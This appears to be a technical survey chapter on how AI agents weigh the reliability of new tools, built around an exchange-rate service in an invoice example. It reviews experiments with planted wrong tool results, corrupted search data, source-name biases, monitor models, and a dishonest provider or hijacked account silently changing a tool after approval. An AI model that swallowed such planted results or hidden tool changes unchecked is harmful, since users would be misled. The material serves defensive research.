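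### What a signature on data proves

Providers can sign data as well as software. If the new service signs its rate of 1.2010, the agent can confirm that the number came from the service and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature will still be valid if the service misread its own feed and the rate is wrong. Investigators could trace the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 back to the shop that repaired it, but its readings were 21 degrees too high.

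C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, attaches a signed record to images, video, audio and documents. The record lists where a file came from and how people or programs have edited it, and includes a digital fingerprint of the content that exposes later changes. It can't show whether a caption is true or whether somebody staged the photograph. A genuine file may have no record, because many websites remove such information when users upload files.

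Signed provenance is more useful against stale data and hidden copying. If the old exchange-rate service signed each rate together with the time it collected it, the agent could see that the rate given as today's was collected last Friday. If both services recorded where they got their data, the agent could see whether they were relying on the same exchange. Each record would help the agent decide how far to trust one answer, or two that agree, though neither would give it the correct rate.

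### Quality scores that nobody has checked against results

Public catalogs contain many tools with visible faults. Chen and Liao, whose RATED system chooses tools for agents, collected 5,172 tools from four platforms for building agents: LangChain, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and n8n. They report that over half had critical flaws such as broken links or missing authentication. *Improving the quality of server entries published to the Official MCP Registry* reports that about half the servers had no configuration details, and only about a third of the rest led to a valid setup. Most faults like these cause obvious failures, so an operator would probably discover them while installing the tool. A catalog survey can find silent errors only by sending the tools questions and checking the answers.

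Chen and Liao also gave every tool a score from 0 to 1 based on its catalog entry:

score = 0.5 × name-description consistency + 0.3 × source credibility + 0.2 × documentation quality.

*Consistency* is a language model's rating of how similar the tool's name is to its description. *Source credibility* depends only on where the tool is listed. Tools from n8n get 0.8, those from the other three platforms get 0.9, official listings get 1.0, and everything else gets 0.6. *Documentation quality* depends only on how long the tool's description and tags are compared with the median lengths.

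None of these three numbers comes from checking a tool's answers, and a publisher could easily raise two of them. For example, a LangChain tool might have a consistency of 0.70 and a description and tags of median length, which earn 0.5 for documentation. It would score 0.35 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.72. If the publisher padded the description and tags until both were three standard units above the median, the documentation score would rise to 0.95 and the total to 0.81. Chen and Liao call a tool "reliable" at 0.80, so this one would qualify without any change to its code. Repeating the tool's name in the description would probably raise the total too.

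By this standard, 56.8 percent of the tools are reliable. If over half of the same tools have critical flaws, at least 6.8 percent must count as reliable despite having critical flaws.

In RATED, the score makes up only a tenth of the final ranking. It also provides a starting point for tools without a history, which the system then adjusts based on which calls fail. But Chen and Liao's simulated outages can't show whether that starting point is good, because they chose the failing tools by how often the test questions required them, not by anything related to the tools' quality. They leave a test on newly added tools to future work.

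An operator could turn a score like this into a prior for a tool's accuracy by checking a sample of tools. If those scoring above 0.80 were right 93 percent of the time and those below it 88 percent, a new tool's prior could be the average for its group. The operator would have to repeat the check once publishers learned what raised the score.

Other catalogs use different signals. Stacklok's criteria for its ToolHive registry include stars (the number of GitHub users who have bookmarked a project), the number of maintainers and the quality of the documentation. MCP Trust Registry scans public servers and grades each from A to F on risks such as excessive permissions. These grades don't measure accuracy, so a currency service could earn an A and still invert every exchange rate. Portel lists a package's age as a possible reputation signal. Waiting a month before adding a new tool gives other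 people time to find serious faults, but a tool can be in a catalog for a month without anyone checking its results.

### How much models respond to reliability labels

Even an accurate rating is useful only if the agent acts on it. In their search experiment, Yang and colleagues attached a reliability label to every search result and instructed six models to consider it when choosing an answer. They also ran a version with the labels but no instruction. The results all contained planted wrong answers, and the models adopted them at these average rates:

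| Label on the results | With an instruction to consider it | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.4% |
| Low | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| High | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| 0.50 | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% | 75.8% |

With the instruction, models adopted wrong answers 4.4 percentage points less often under "Low" than under "High", counting only questions where the wrong answer reached the model both times. The effect is small but statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval of 2.9 to 5.9 points. The difference between 0.10 and 0.95 was 2.3 points, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without the instruction, no label had a significant effect on the average.

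A reasoner that took the labels at face value would usually react much more strongly, because it would keep its own answer whenever its confidence in that answer exceeded the source's labeled reliability. Suppose a model is 98 percent sure of its answer on 40 percent of the questions, 40 percent sure on another 30 percent, and 5 percent sure on the rest. Its average confidence is then about 53 percent, which matches the six models' score from memory. With results labeled 0.95, it should accept the search answer on the last two groups, or 60 percent of the questions. With results labeled 0.10, it should accept the search answer only on the last group, or 30 percent. Its acceptance rate would therefore drop by 30 points, compared with about two in the experiment.

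The 30 points depend on how the model's confidence varies, which the experiment didn't measure. If a model were either 99 percent sure or almost clueless, it should accept the same answers under both labels, because even a source that is right one time in ten is better than no idea. When it relies on such a source, it should at least warn the user.

The models also had some reason to discount the low labels, because all the relevant results agreed. Suppose five independent pages, each right only 10 percent of the time, give the same answer to a question with 20 equally likely wrong answers. That answer is about 73 percent likely to be right, because five unreliable pages would seldom contain the same mistake by chance. This reasoning fails if the pages copy one another, as web pages often do.

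Labels naming a source made little difference either. With the instruction, adoption was 72.4 percent for results labeled Wikipedia, 72.2 for Reuters, 72.0 for Reddit and 71.1 for X. The original web addresses were still visible to the models, and often showed that a page labeled Reuters came from somewhere else.

Models adopted results labeled "High" about as often as results with no label. If the same is true of other tools, an agent would treat an unlabeled new service much like one that somebody had vouched for. Labeling 100 wrong search results "Low" would have kept only four or five out of the final answers, so an operator with good evidence against a tool can't count on a label to make the agent cautious. Because Yang and colleagues labeled only wrong results, the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers a "Low" label would lead models to reject.

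### Which sources models prefer

Models respond more strongly to a source's name in some other settings. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but different sources, and asked which was better. The larger models strongly preferred some sources, and different models mostly preferred the same ones.

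Some of these preferences were sensible. The models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the subject was medicine, and 19 percent of the time when it was computer vision. Others depended on wording. Models often reacted differently to a news source when the description gave its age than when it gave the year it was established, though both meant the same thing. An agent might therefore treat a tool differently depending on whether the operator states its age or the year it was released.

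GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name, but only 53 percent under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit how models recognize names. A tool whose domain resembles a famous company's could pass the registry's ownership check and also benefit from the model's bias toward that company.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) removed the effect of familiar names by using invented sources and facts. Each of 13 models saw two tables that disagreed about, for example, a fictional person's nationality. The researchers measured how much attributing each table to a source shifted the model's choice. Most models favored government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They all favored a table with a named source over one marked "No source available", and they tended to favor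 newspapers with larger circulations. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

A new tool might gain credibility with a model simply by attaching an invented name to its data, even though the name is no evidence of accuracy. Repetition could also mislead an agent with several tools, since two services that resell the same wrong rate could outweigh one with a more accurate rate.

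In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared results from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

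The next comparison covered pairs where one result met one more requirement than the other and the agent chose only one. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, agents typically chose the worse result 68 percent of the time. When the sites were reversed, the figure was 2 percent, and when the model had no clear preference about either site, it was 19 percent.

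The name itself explains part of this, because hiding it weakened the preference, and agents chose the same item more often when it was relabeled with a preferred source. Song and colleagues also showed how training could produce the habit, since models learned to favor a source when better items came from it more often in the training examples. That shortcut is reasonable when an agent knows nothing else about an item, but here the agent also had the item's description. However, the judge that scored the results saw only titles and short extracts, so the agent may sometimes have learned something useful from a site's name that the extract left out.

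None of these three studies tests whether preferred sources are more accurate. Schuster and colleagues used fictional facts, Khan and colleagues kept the content equivalent, and Song and colleagues measured how well results fit a request. Ashkinaze and colleagues did test this with news sites and found that models barely favored the more reliable ones. A famous publisher's earlier products can still be a fair reference class for its new one, but the operator should base that judgment on those products' records, not on the model's preference for the name.

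### Updates that keep the old name

When the invoice company approves a service, it approves a particular description and program, and either can later change under the same name. Publishers can't edit an entry's details in the Model Context Protocol registry after publishing it. To make an update, they must publish a new entry with a new version number, so an operator can see that something has changed.

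If the tool is a package on the company's own computers, the company can keep using the version it tested. It can't do this with a service that runs on the provider's computers, because the registry entry only points to an address, and the provider can change the program there without publishing a new version.

A new description can cause errors even if the program stays the same. Suppose the provider deletes an instruction to put the foreign currency first from the tool's description. The agent might then request USD/EUR instead of EUR/USD, receive 0.8584 and value the 40,000-euro invoice at $34,336 instead of $46,600. The service would have answered correctly, so its record of correct answers would not protect against this error. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a server operator's account of this problem, notes that rewording a description changes how a model uses the tool. It also cites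 a study of 10,240 servers in which about 13 percent had significant mismatches between their descriptions and their code.

According to MCProspero, most applications in March 2026 ignored a server's notice that its tools had changed. The protocol's July 2026 revision requires servers to state how long an application can treat a list of tools as fresh (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An application that fetches the list again after that time will get any new descriptions, but it won't detect a change in a tool's code if the description stays the same.

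The company has to decide how much of the old record to keep after an update. Suppose it checks one rate a week and the service changes every four weeks. If the company started again after each update, it would never have more than four results to judge by. If it kept the whole record, one bad update could go unnoticed among years of good results. If it halved the weight of the record at each update, the record would never count for more than eight results, and even a flawless service that started at Beta(9,1) would never have an estimated reliability above 94 percent. Keeping 90 percent of the weight would raise these limits to 40 results and 98 percent.

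The service's version history can help the company choose. If the company checked the service after each of 50 updates and found no new faults, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6 percent of updates break something. A long list of versions that nobody checked would show only that the provider updates the service often.

The right check also depends on what changed. If the tool's description changed, the company should test whether the agent still makes the right requests. If the program changed, the company should repeat some queries with known answers. If the service has switched data suppliers, its old record is hardly any guide to the accuracy of its rates, so the company should treat the service almost as a new tool.

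A dishonest provider can also publish a harmless tool and change it after customers approve it, or somebody can take over an honest provider's account. The registry's ownership checks wouldn't catch either, because the person publishing the update would control the right account. The company can save a copy of the description it approved and have its software block the tool if the description changes. If only the program on the provider's computers changes, the company has to keep checking the rates to find out.

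## Trials of methods that make agents more discerning

Reliability labels hardly changed how often agents accepted wrong search results, so researchers have also tried changing an agent's instructions, its model and the software around it. A good method makes the agent accept fewer wrong results without making it reject many correct ones.

The right balance depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a remedy prevents *g* mistakes per hundred wrong results but causes *h* mistakes per hundred correct ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the remedy helps only when the tool's error rate is above *h*/(*g* + *h*). For a remedy that prevents eight mistakes and causes three, that threshold is about 27 percent. The invoice company expects its new exchange-rate service to be wrong 10 percent of the time and its old one 1.1 percent, so this remedy would do more harm than good with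 either.

### Instructions in the prompt

Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt on six models. "Compare" told the model to compare what a tool returned with its own knowledge and the constraints of the task. "Verify" told it to use tools again when a return conflicted with what it knew. "Disclose" told it to report conflicts and explain the basis for its answer. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is the adoption rate for plausible planted errors:

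| Tool | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

"Compare" reduced adoption the most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made the models reject good information. By the formula above, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 30 percent of those tools' results were wrong. The real threshold would be higher, because this estimate assumes that a model gives the right answer whenever it rejects a planted one. With a search tool that is wrong 10 percent of the time, "Compare" would lower overall accuracy by about two points.

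"Verify" barely reduced accuracy, so it is worth adding for nearly any tool if the extra calls are cheap. But it still missed 70 percent of the plausible search errors. A second call to the same altered tool couldn't supply the right answer, but an agent with a second, reliable tool might do better.

Other prompts have had similarly modest effects. Kraishan asked agents to check the result after each call, but this did not close the gap between how often they noticed announced errors and silent ones. Zhang and colleagues warned agents that tool feedback might be unreliable, then corrupted 30, 50 or 70 percent of the search results. The warning raised Qwen2.5-7B's HotpotQA score by 3 to 6 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 1 to 5.

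Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to make up a value. False results fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent of runs, while correct results barely changed. But with partial data, the false-result rate went from 38 to 40 percent. The instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed data is missing.

Letting a model write out its reasoning helped. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, false results rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent, and from 38 to 52 percent with partial data. However, Kraishan found that models specially trained to reason noticed failures less often than ordinary versions of the same models, and recovered no more often.

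### After the agent rejects a result

Zhang and colleagues also tested a program that filters search results. It runs every search twice and compares the words in the two results. If enough words overlap, it passes the result to the agent. Otherwise, it reports that the search found nothing.

In the runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this filter never accepted a corrupted result. It accepted 51 percent of results when 30 percent were corrupted, 23 percent when half were, and 8 percent when 70 percent were. These figures are close to the chances that two independent results are both correct, which are 49, 25 and 9 percent. So at the lowest corruption rate, the filter also discarded about three in ten correct results.

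Even with no false acceptances, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 0.5, 3.6 and 5.9 points at the three corruption rates, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 1.7, 3.3 and 4.8 points. An agent that gets no search results has to rely on its own knowledge. Without any evidence, Qwen scored 22.3 on these questions and Llama scored 2.9. Llama did better with a mixture of good and bad results than with very few results.

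The same pattern appeared within one model. At 70 percent corruption, filtering raised Qwen's success rate by 27 points on questions it could answer without tools and lowered it by about one point on the rest. This evidence is only suggestive, because the differences did not consistently meet the statistical threshold that Zhang and colleagues set in advance.

The invoice agent can reject a suspicious rate from the new exchange-rate service with little harm, because it can use the old service or hold the payment. Rejecting a new tool's results would do much more harm if that tool were the company's only source for some kind of data.

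Running the same query twice also wouldn't catch a frozen feed, so the second query should go to a different service.

### Training, steering and stated confidence

Yang and colleagues tried several standard training methods on search questions with synthetic results. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate good examples, which in one version included some that resisted wrong results. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same wrong result and makes the model more likely to give the one that resists it. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has the model try each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Here the score depended on whether the answer was correct, even when the search results were wrong.

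Each cell gives accuracy with correct returns, then the adoption rate for planted errors:

| Model | Before training | SFT with resistance examples | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8% / 83.1% | 90.7% / 78.6% | 91.1% / 78.4% | 92.1% / 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5% / 68.8% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 94.7% / 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 71.6% | 95.2% / 66.1% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

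Only DPO reduced adoption in all three models, by between 1.1 and 4.7 points. It also reduced accuracy with correct returns, so it would help overall only if roughly 20 to 35 percent of returns were wrong. SFT increased adoption in GPT-OSS-20B and reduced its accuracy with correct returns. In a separate trial, Yang and colleagues used *on-policy distillation*, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's predictions for them. All three resulting versions of Gemma-4-12B adopted more errors and were less accurate with correct returns.

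Larger training runs might do better, but made-up search results still couldn't teach a model how reliable the invoice company's new service is. They could teach it to spot signs of an error, or to trust search results less in general. To judge the new service, the model would have to learn to use a track record, as the small models did in Zhou and colleagues' two-step training.

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its trained weights. Yang and colleagues measured the average difference between a model's activity after wrong and after correct results from the Python tool, then added a multiple of this difference to the activity as the model worked. A simple classifier could distinguish activity after wrong results from activity after correct ones almost perfectly in all three models. The models' activity therefore carried information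 about the errors, even though the models often accepted the wrong results. This is less surprising where a model could do the sum itself or where the result had the wrong sign, as half of the wrong results did.

Mild steering made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer of the tool's errors and answer more problems correctly, without reducing accuracy when the tool was right. The other two models also adopted fewer errors but didn't gain as much accuracy, so they must have replaced many of the rejected numbers with other wrong answers. All three models lost accuracy at the strongest setting, even when the tool was right. The test used only 100 arithmetic problems, and steering requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

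Xuan and colleagues trained models to state their confidence more accurately. The reward depends on whether the answer is right and on the model's stated confidence *q*, from 0 to 1. In a version with equal weights, a right answer scores 2 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*². The model's average reward is then highest when *q* equals its true chance of being right.

An earlier scheme lacked the extra 1 for a right answer. An answer given with zero confidence earned nothing whether it was right or wrong, so the scheme did little to encourage right answers. Training Qwen2.5-3B that way produced well-calibrated confidence, but accuracy on Natural Questions was 22.3 percent, compared with 43.1 percent under ordinary training. With the new reward, accuracy was 45.5 percent and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 30 points, down from 53. On a set of questions unlike those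 in training, the gap fell from 61 points to 19.

These are still large gaps, and the largest model in the study had only 7 billion weights. Better-calibrated confidence could help the invoice company decide which payments to hold, but it doesn't make the agent choose the right rate. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging words early in runs that later failed, but still followed the misleading evidence.

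### Monitors that check the agent's work

Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model to monitor the agent. Once a tool returns an error, the monitor reads the record of the agent's work after every step. It can send the agent advice up to five times per run, such as to stop repeating a call that will never succeed.

The system also checks the final answer, mostly with ordinary code. It searches the tool outputs for the answer's main values and flags the answer if none of them appears. If the answer contains no value to check, it prompts the agent to restate the result. For sums, averages and counts, it repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. Finally, the monitor checks whether the agent has answered the question that was asked. The agent can revise its answer once after a flag, so a mistaken flag need not ruin a correct answer.

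An early version asked the monitor whether an answer was made up. Of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones. With the code checks, correct results rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent of runs with a fault, and false ones fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. The benefit varied between agents. Llama-3.1-70B's share of correct results rose from 33 to 55 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 5.7 points and its share of false results fell by 6.9 points. Some objections to correct answers came from the recalculation step, which misread certain tasks.

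The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run on top of the agent's 11 steps, which is expensive for small payments. It helped least with silent errors. In runs with partial data, false results fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, and the monitor never acted in 224 of those 324 runs because no tool had reported an error.

Checking an answer against tool outputs catches values the agent invented but misses errors in the outputs themselves. If the new exchange-rate service wrongly returns 1.2010 and the agent uses it, the answer passes because the rate matches the tool's output. If an agent ignored a wrong tool result and gave the right answer from memory, the same check could flag that answer.

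*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a cheaper method that checks the tool's output directly. A program finds rules that held for every output in past normal runs. For example, a price may always be positive, a reply may always repeat the product code in the request, or one number may always be a fixed multiple of another. When a new output breaks a rule, the program leaves the output in place but adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use.

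In ToolMaze, four models completed 10.9 percent of tasks with silent faults without the notes and 28.1 percent with them. Giving two of the models a large budget for extra reasoning barely changed their scores without the notes. The list of alternative tools seems to account for the notes' benefit, since a warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. A developer who adds an automatic warning about the new exchange-rate service should also name the old one as an alternative.

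The notes added 7 percent to the cost of a run. A reviewer model that checked each call before it ran added 498 percent and helped less. When the tools worked, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the program, because the notes caused five runs to succeed and five others to fail.

The rules flagged about 80 percent of ToolMaze's silent faults, but only about 46 percent of faults modeled on real incidents. With one of the two models, the program caught 25 of the 30 incident-based faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of the 27 hidden in plausible text. Rules like these would not flag a rate of 1.2010, because it is positive and in the right format. The company could add a rule that a rate must be within 1 percent of the previous day's, but that would also flag real jumps in the euro.

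### Keeping scores for tools

A more direct approach is to record how each tool performs and use the record to choose between tools. The RATED system, by Chen and Liao, works as follows:

1. It gives every tool a starting score based on its catalog entry.
2. When a request arrives, it finds the ten tools whose descriptions match it best.
3. For each of the ten, it predicts the chance of success from the tool's results on similar requests, and adds a small bonus if there have been few of them.
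4. It calculates a total that is 75 percent description match, 15 percent predicted success with the bonus, and 10 percent catalog score. It then calls the tool with the highest total.
5. It reduces the weight of that tool's earlier results by 5 percent and adds the new result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for an error or timeout.

Steps 3 and 5 use a bandit method called *discounted LinUCB*. The full version represents each request as a long list of numbers, but if every request is of the same kind, RATED needs only two totals for each tool: *A*, the weighted number of calls, and *b*, the weighted number of successes. Its estimate is *b*/*A*, and the bonus is 0.1/√*A*.

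RATED gives a new tool's catalog score the weight of one result, whereas the Beta(9,1) prior has the weight of ten. A new tool with a catalog score of 0.72 starts with *A* = 1 and *b* = 0.72. If the first call fails, *A* becomes 0.95 + 1 = 1.95 and *b* becomes 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684, so the estimate, *b*/*A*, drops to 0.35. A tool with a long record of successes has totals near 20, so one failure lowers its estimate only from 1.00 to 0.95, and it would take 14 failures in a row to bring the estimate below 0.5.

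Chen and Liao tested RATED by making 30 percent of the relevant tools fail permanently. They counted how often each method chose a failing tool and how often it succeeded with the right one:

| Method | Chose a failing tool | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| RATED | 2.9% | 82.1% |
| RATED without feedback from calls | 19.4% | 78.7% |
| Try up to three tools per request | 19.1% | 82.9% |
| Drop a tool forever after one failure | 1.9% | 80.2% |

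Feedback kept RATED away from failing tools, but its success rate rose by only 3.4 points. When the right tool is down, avoiding it often means choosing a tool that works but doesn't do the job. Trying another tool after a failure, without any memory of past failures, did slightly better. This method wastes a call on about a fifth of requests, which matters little if calls are quick and cheap.

The trial also didn't include tools that recover. RATED updates a tool's record only when it calls that tool, so the record stays the same once RATED stops using it. RATED could therefore keep avoiding a service that was down for an hour long after it was working again, unless the operator kept testing it in shadow mode.

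Silent errors would raise a tool's score in RATED, because RATED counts them as successes. If the new exchange-rate service returned 30 wrong rates in a row without an error message, its estimated reliability would rise above 99 percent. The company could use the same algorithm safely if it recorded results only after comparing the rates with the bank's statements.

### Records of how to recover

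*Bayesian Tool Memory* records how often an agent recovered from each kind of error with each tool. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put these records in the agent's prompt as Beta counts, along with fixed advice on when to retry and a list of tools that can replace one another. The counts measure the chance of finishing the task after an error, not the chance that a tool's output is correct.

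On 402 retail customer-service tasks with frequent tool faults, the memory raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 20.1 to 36.9 percent, and it did no harm when the tools worked. But the benefit came from errors that the agent could see:

| Fault | Success without the memory | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% |
| Malformed response | 11.5% | 36.8% |
| Partial data | 20.6% | 29.1% |
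| Stale data | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Wrong facts | 33.8% | 29.2% |

The memory contains advice on what to do after an error, which is little use if the agent hasn't noticed the error. The drop for wrong facts could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

Chen and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks where it had to retry, switch to another tool or give up. The trained model succeeded on 26.4 percent of tasks without the memory and 40.8 percent with it. For wrong facts, it scored 39.8 percent with the memory. These results are more encouraging than those from Yang and colleagues' training, although the tasks and faults were different and Chen and colleagues trained each model only once.

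In another of their comparisons, on a larger set of tasks, a tool's lack of history made surprisingly little difference. The agent succeeded 23.2 percent of the time without the memory and 33.7 percent with the fixed advice and uninformative starting counts. Updating those counts after each task raised the success rate to 40.8 percent. Starting with counts from earlier runs and updating them gave 41.6 percent. New counts quickly became almost as useful as old ones, but the system received feedback after every task on whether the agent had really succeeded. An invoice agent doesn't get that feedback until somebody checks the payment.

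Wu and colleagues' Bayesian-Agent keeps similar records for an agent's written procedures, or *skills*, and uses them to decide when to repair, split, shorten or retire one. It retires a skill only after at least three failures and if the estimated success rate is below 45 percent, so one unlucky result can't remove a good skill. Using Bayesian-Agent's own simple agent software, two models each solved 28 of 40 financial tasks, compared with 15 and 18 when raw success rates replaced the Bayesian estimates. With different agent software, the two methods tied on one model and the Bayesian method led by 26 to 23 on the other.

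In another mode, Bayesian-Agent used the record of a finished run to retry only the failed tasks, raising the score on a financial test from 45 to 65 percent. Retrying only failed tasks could not lower the score, and a second attempt without the record would probably have solved some of them too. Wu and colleagues consider the method less suitable when failures come from unavailable tools or data, or when conditions change quickly.

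*Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for uncertainty. The system chooses the procedure with the highest score, which is the expected reward, minus the expected penalty for failure, plus a constant λ times the *entropy* of the procedure's Beta distribution, a measure of how spread out the belief is. For the two exchange-rate services, with a reward of 1 and a failure penalty of 1, the new service would score 0.80 before the bonus and the old one 0.98. The entropies are about −1.3 and −4.3, so the system would call the new service whenever λ was above 0.06. The bonus is reasonable when choosing a service to test, but it is a bad basis for deciding which rate to pay.

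Search systems can also use reliability estimates, by ranking a reliable site's pages above equally relevant pages from a less reliable one. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* does this with hand-set scores. If a system multiplies relevance by reliability, a new source's starting score has a large effect. To outrank a source scored at 0.99, a new source that starts at 0.90 needs to be 10 percent more relevant, while one that starts at 0.50 needs to be almost twice as relevant. The agent may therefore never read the lower-scored source's pages, in which case nobody will find out how good they are. Ranking also affects only which pages the agent reads, not how much it believes them.

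### Remedies that work from the first day

These trials rarely used newly added tools, so what suits one has to be judged mainly by what each remedy needs before it can work:

| Remedy | What it needs | Could it catch a plausible wrong rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify conflicts | A reason for the agent to see a conflict | Sometimes |
| Rules from the tool's documentation | A published output format | Only if the rate breaks a rule |
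| Rules learned from past outputs | Several outputs known to be correct | Only if the rate breaks a rule |
| Comparison with an established tool | Another source for the same data | Yes, unless both have the same fault |
| Reliability record | Checked results | Not by itself, but it shows which source to prefer |

Rules from the documentation can work on the first call. In a test with one model, Panthi and Abdelfattah's program completed 21 of 80 tasks using only these rules, 25 using rules learned from past outputs, and 13 with neither. The documentation rules produced more warnings and usually listed fewer alternatives. Learned rules are risky for an unchecked tool. If the new service had its currency pairs reversed from the start, the program would learn the reversed rates as normal.

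The best way to protect against errors from the second exchange-rate service is to compare its rates with those from the first, instruct the agent to verify conflicts, and give it a clear fallback when the two disagree. Reliability scores become useful once the bookkeeper has checked some results. More training or steering is a poor choice for one new service, because the gains so far are small and it would also affect how the agent uses every other tool.

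A new tool that takes actions needs a different safeguard. If the connection to a bank times out while an agent is paying a supplier, the payment may already have gone through, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a program that wraps each action and checks the outcome before any retry. If the action has worked, the program reports success. If it clearly hasn't, the program repeats the request with the same identification key, which lets the receiving system ignore duplicates. If the result is unclear, the program waits and checks again.

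In simulated office tasks, this sharply reduced duplicate actions, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. The program needs no track record for the tool, but an engineer has to write a check for each kind of action. For a payment, that check should confirm the supplier, the amount and the invoice number, because an existing record could still be incomplete.

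## How to measure whether an agent's trust is calibrated

An agent can look sensible or gullible depending on which mistakes a researcher counts. In the corruption experiments, an agent fails when it accepts a wrong result from a tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a set of tests presented at an ICML workshop, counts ignoring a tool's result as a failure. An agent that believed every tool would ignore no results in Soni's tests, but it would accept every planted error in the corruption experiments.

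Soni wrote 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would probably remember. The agent passes if it calls the tool and reports the tool's value. In the other 250, it should answer without calling a tool. Once the agent receives a tool's result, it must write its answer and can't make a second call to check.

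Of the 19 models in the main comparison, Grok-4.3 did best, passing 86.3 percent of the tasks that needed a tool. In most of its failures it never called the tool. It called the tool and ignored the result in only 1.7 percent of tasks. Three of the models also took part in Yang and colleagues' search experiment:

| Model | Soni: never called the tool | Soni: ignored the result | Yang: adopted plausible search errors |
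|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.1% | 2.7% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.5% | 4.3% | 61.4% |

The last two columns may largely reflect one habit, because in both experiments a tool's result contradicts the model's memory and the model usually accepts the result. Soni's scoring is fair for a share price, which the model can't supply from memory. But if a remembered value is still correct, the simulated result is in effect a planted error, and the agent has to accept it to pass. Soni's 250 other tasks test whether an agent calls tools needlessly, so they don't show whether it can reject a wrong result.

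The models ignored tool results most often in finance, where the median rate was 12.2 percent, compared with 0.7 percent in cybersecurity. A calibrated agent should rely on the tool for share prices, which go out of date faster than most things a model remembers. However, both rates come from a program that checked whether the answer contained the expected value, so it may have counted some reworded answers as ignoring the tool.

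### Scoring both kinds of mistake

A fair test includes cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong. *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, a 2024 paper on how models use outside information, averages a model's accuracy in the two kinds of case.

A plain average of an agent's accuracy when the tool is right and its accuracy when the tool is wrong can also mislead, because it treats the tool as if it were wrong half the time. Suppose a model's memory is right 70 percent of the time. An agent that always follows the tool scores 100 percent when the tool is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 50. An agent that ignores the tool and relies on memory scores 70 in both cases, so its average is higher. But if the tool is wrong only 10 percent of the time, the first agent would answer 90 percent of questions correctly and the second 70 percent. It is better to report both accuracies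 and then weight them by the tool's expected error rate.

It also matters whether the agent trusts the tool in the right cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies people who receive advice from an AI system. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. It then distinguishes between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

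The same split works for an agent with two exchange-rate services. Suppose the services disagree on 100 invoices and exactly one is right each time. On 20 invoices, a date stamp shows that the old service's rate is stale, and the new service is right on 18 of them. On the other 80, the new service is right only four times. An agent that reads the date stamps and follows the new service only on those 20 invoices gets 94 of the 100 right. An agent that follows the new service on 20 invoices chosen at random relies on it just as often but gets about 67 right. An agent that always follows the old service gets 78 right.

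### What each measure leaves out

No single number covers all of this, so a good test reports several:

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | How often planted errors reach the final answer | Whether accepting them was reasonable |
| Override rate | The same, on questions the model can answer alone | How sure the model was of its own answer |
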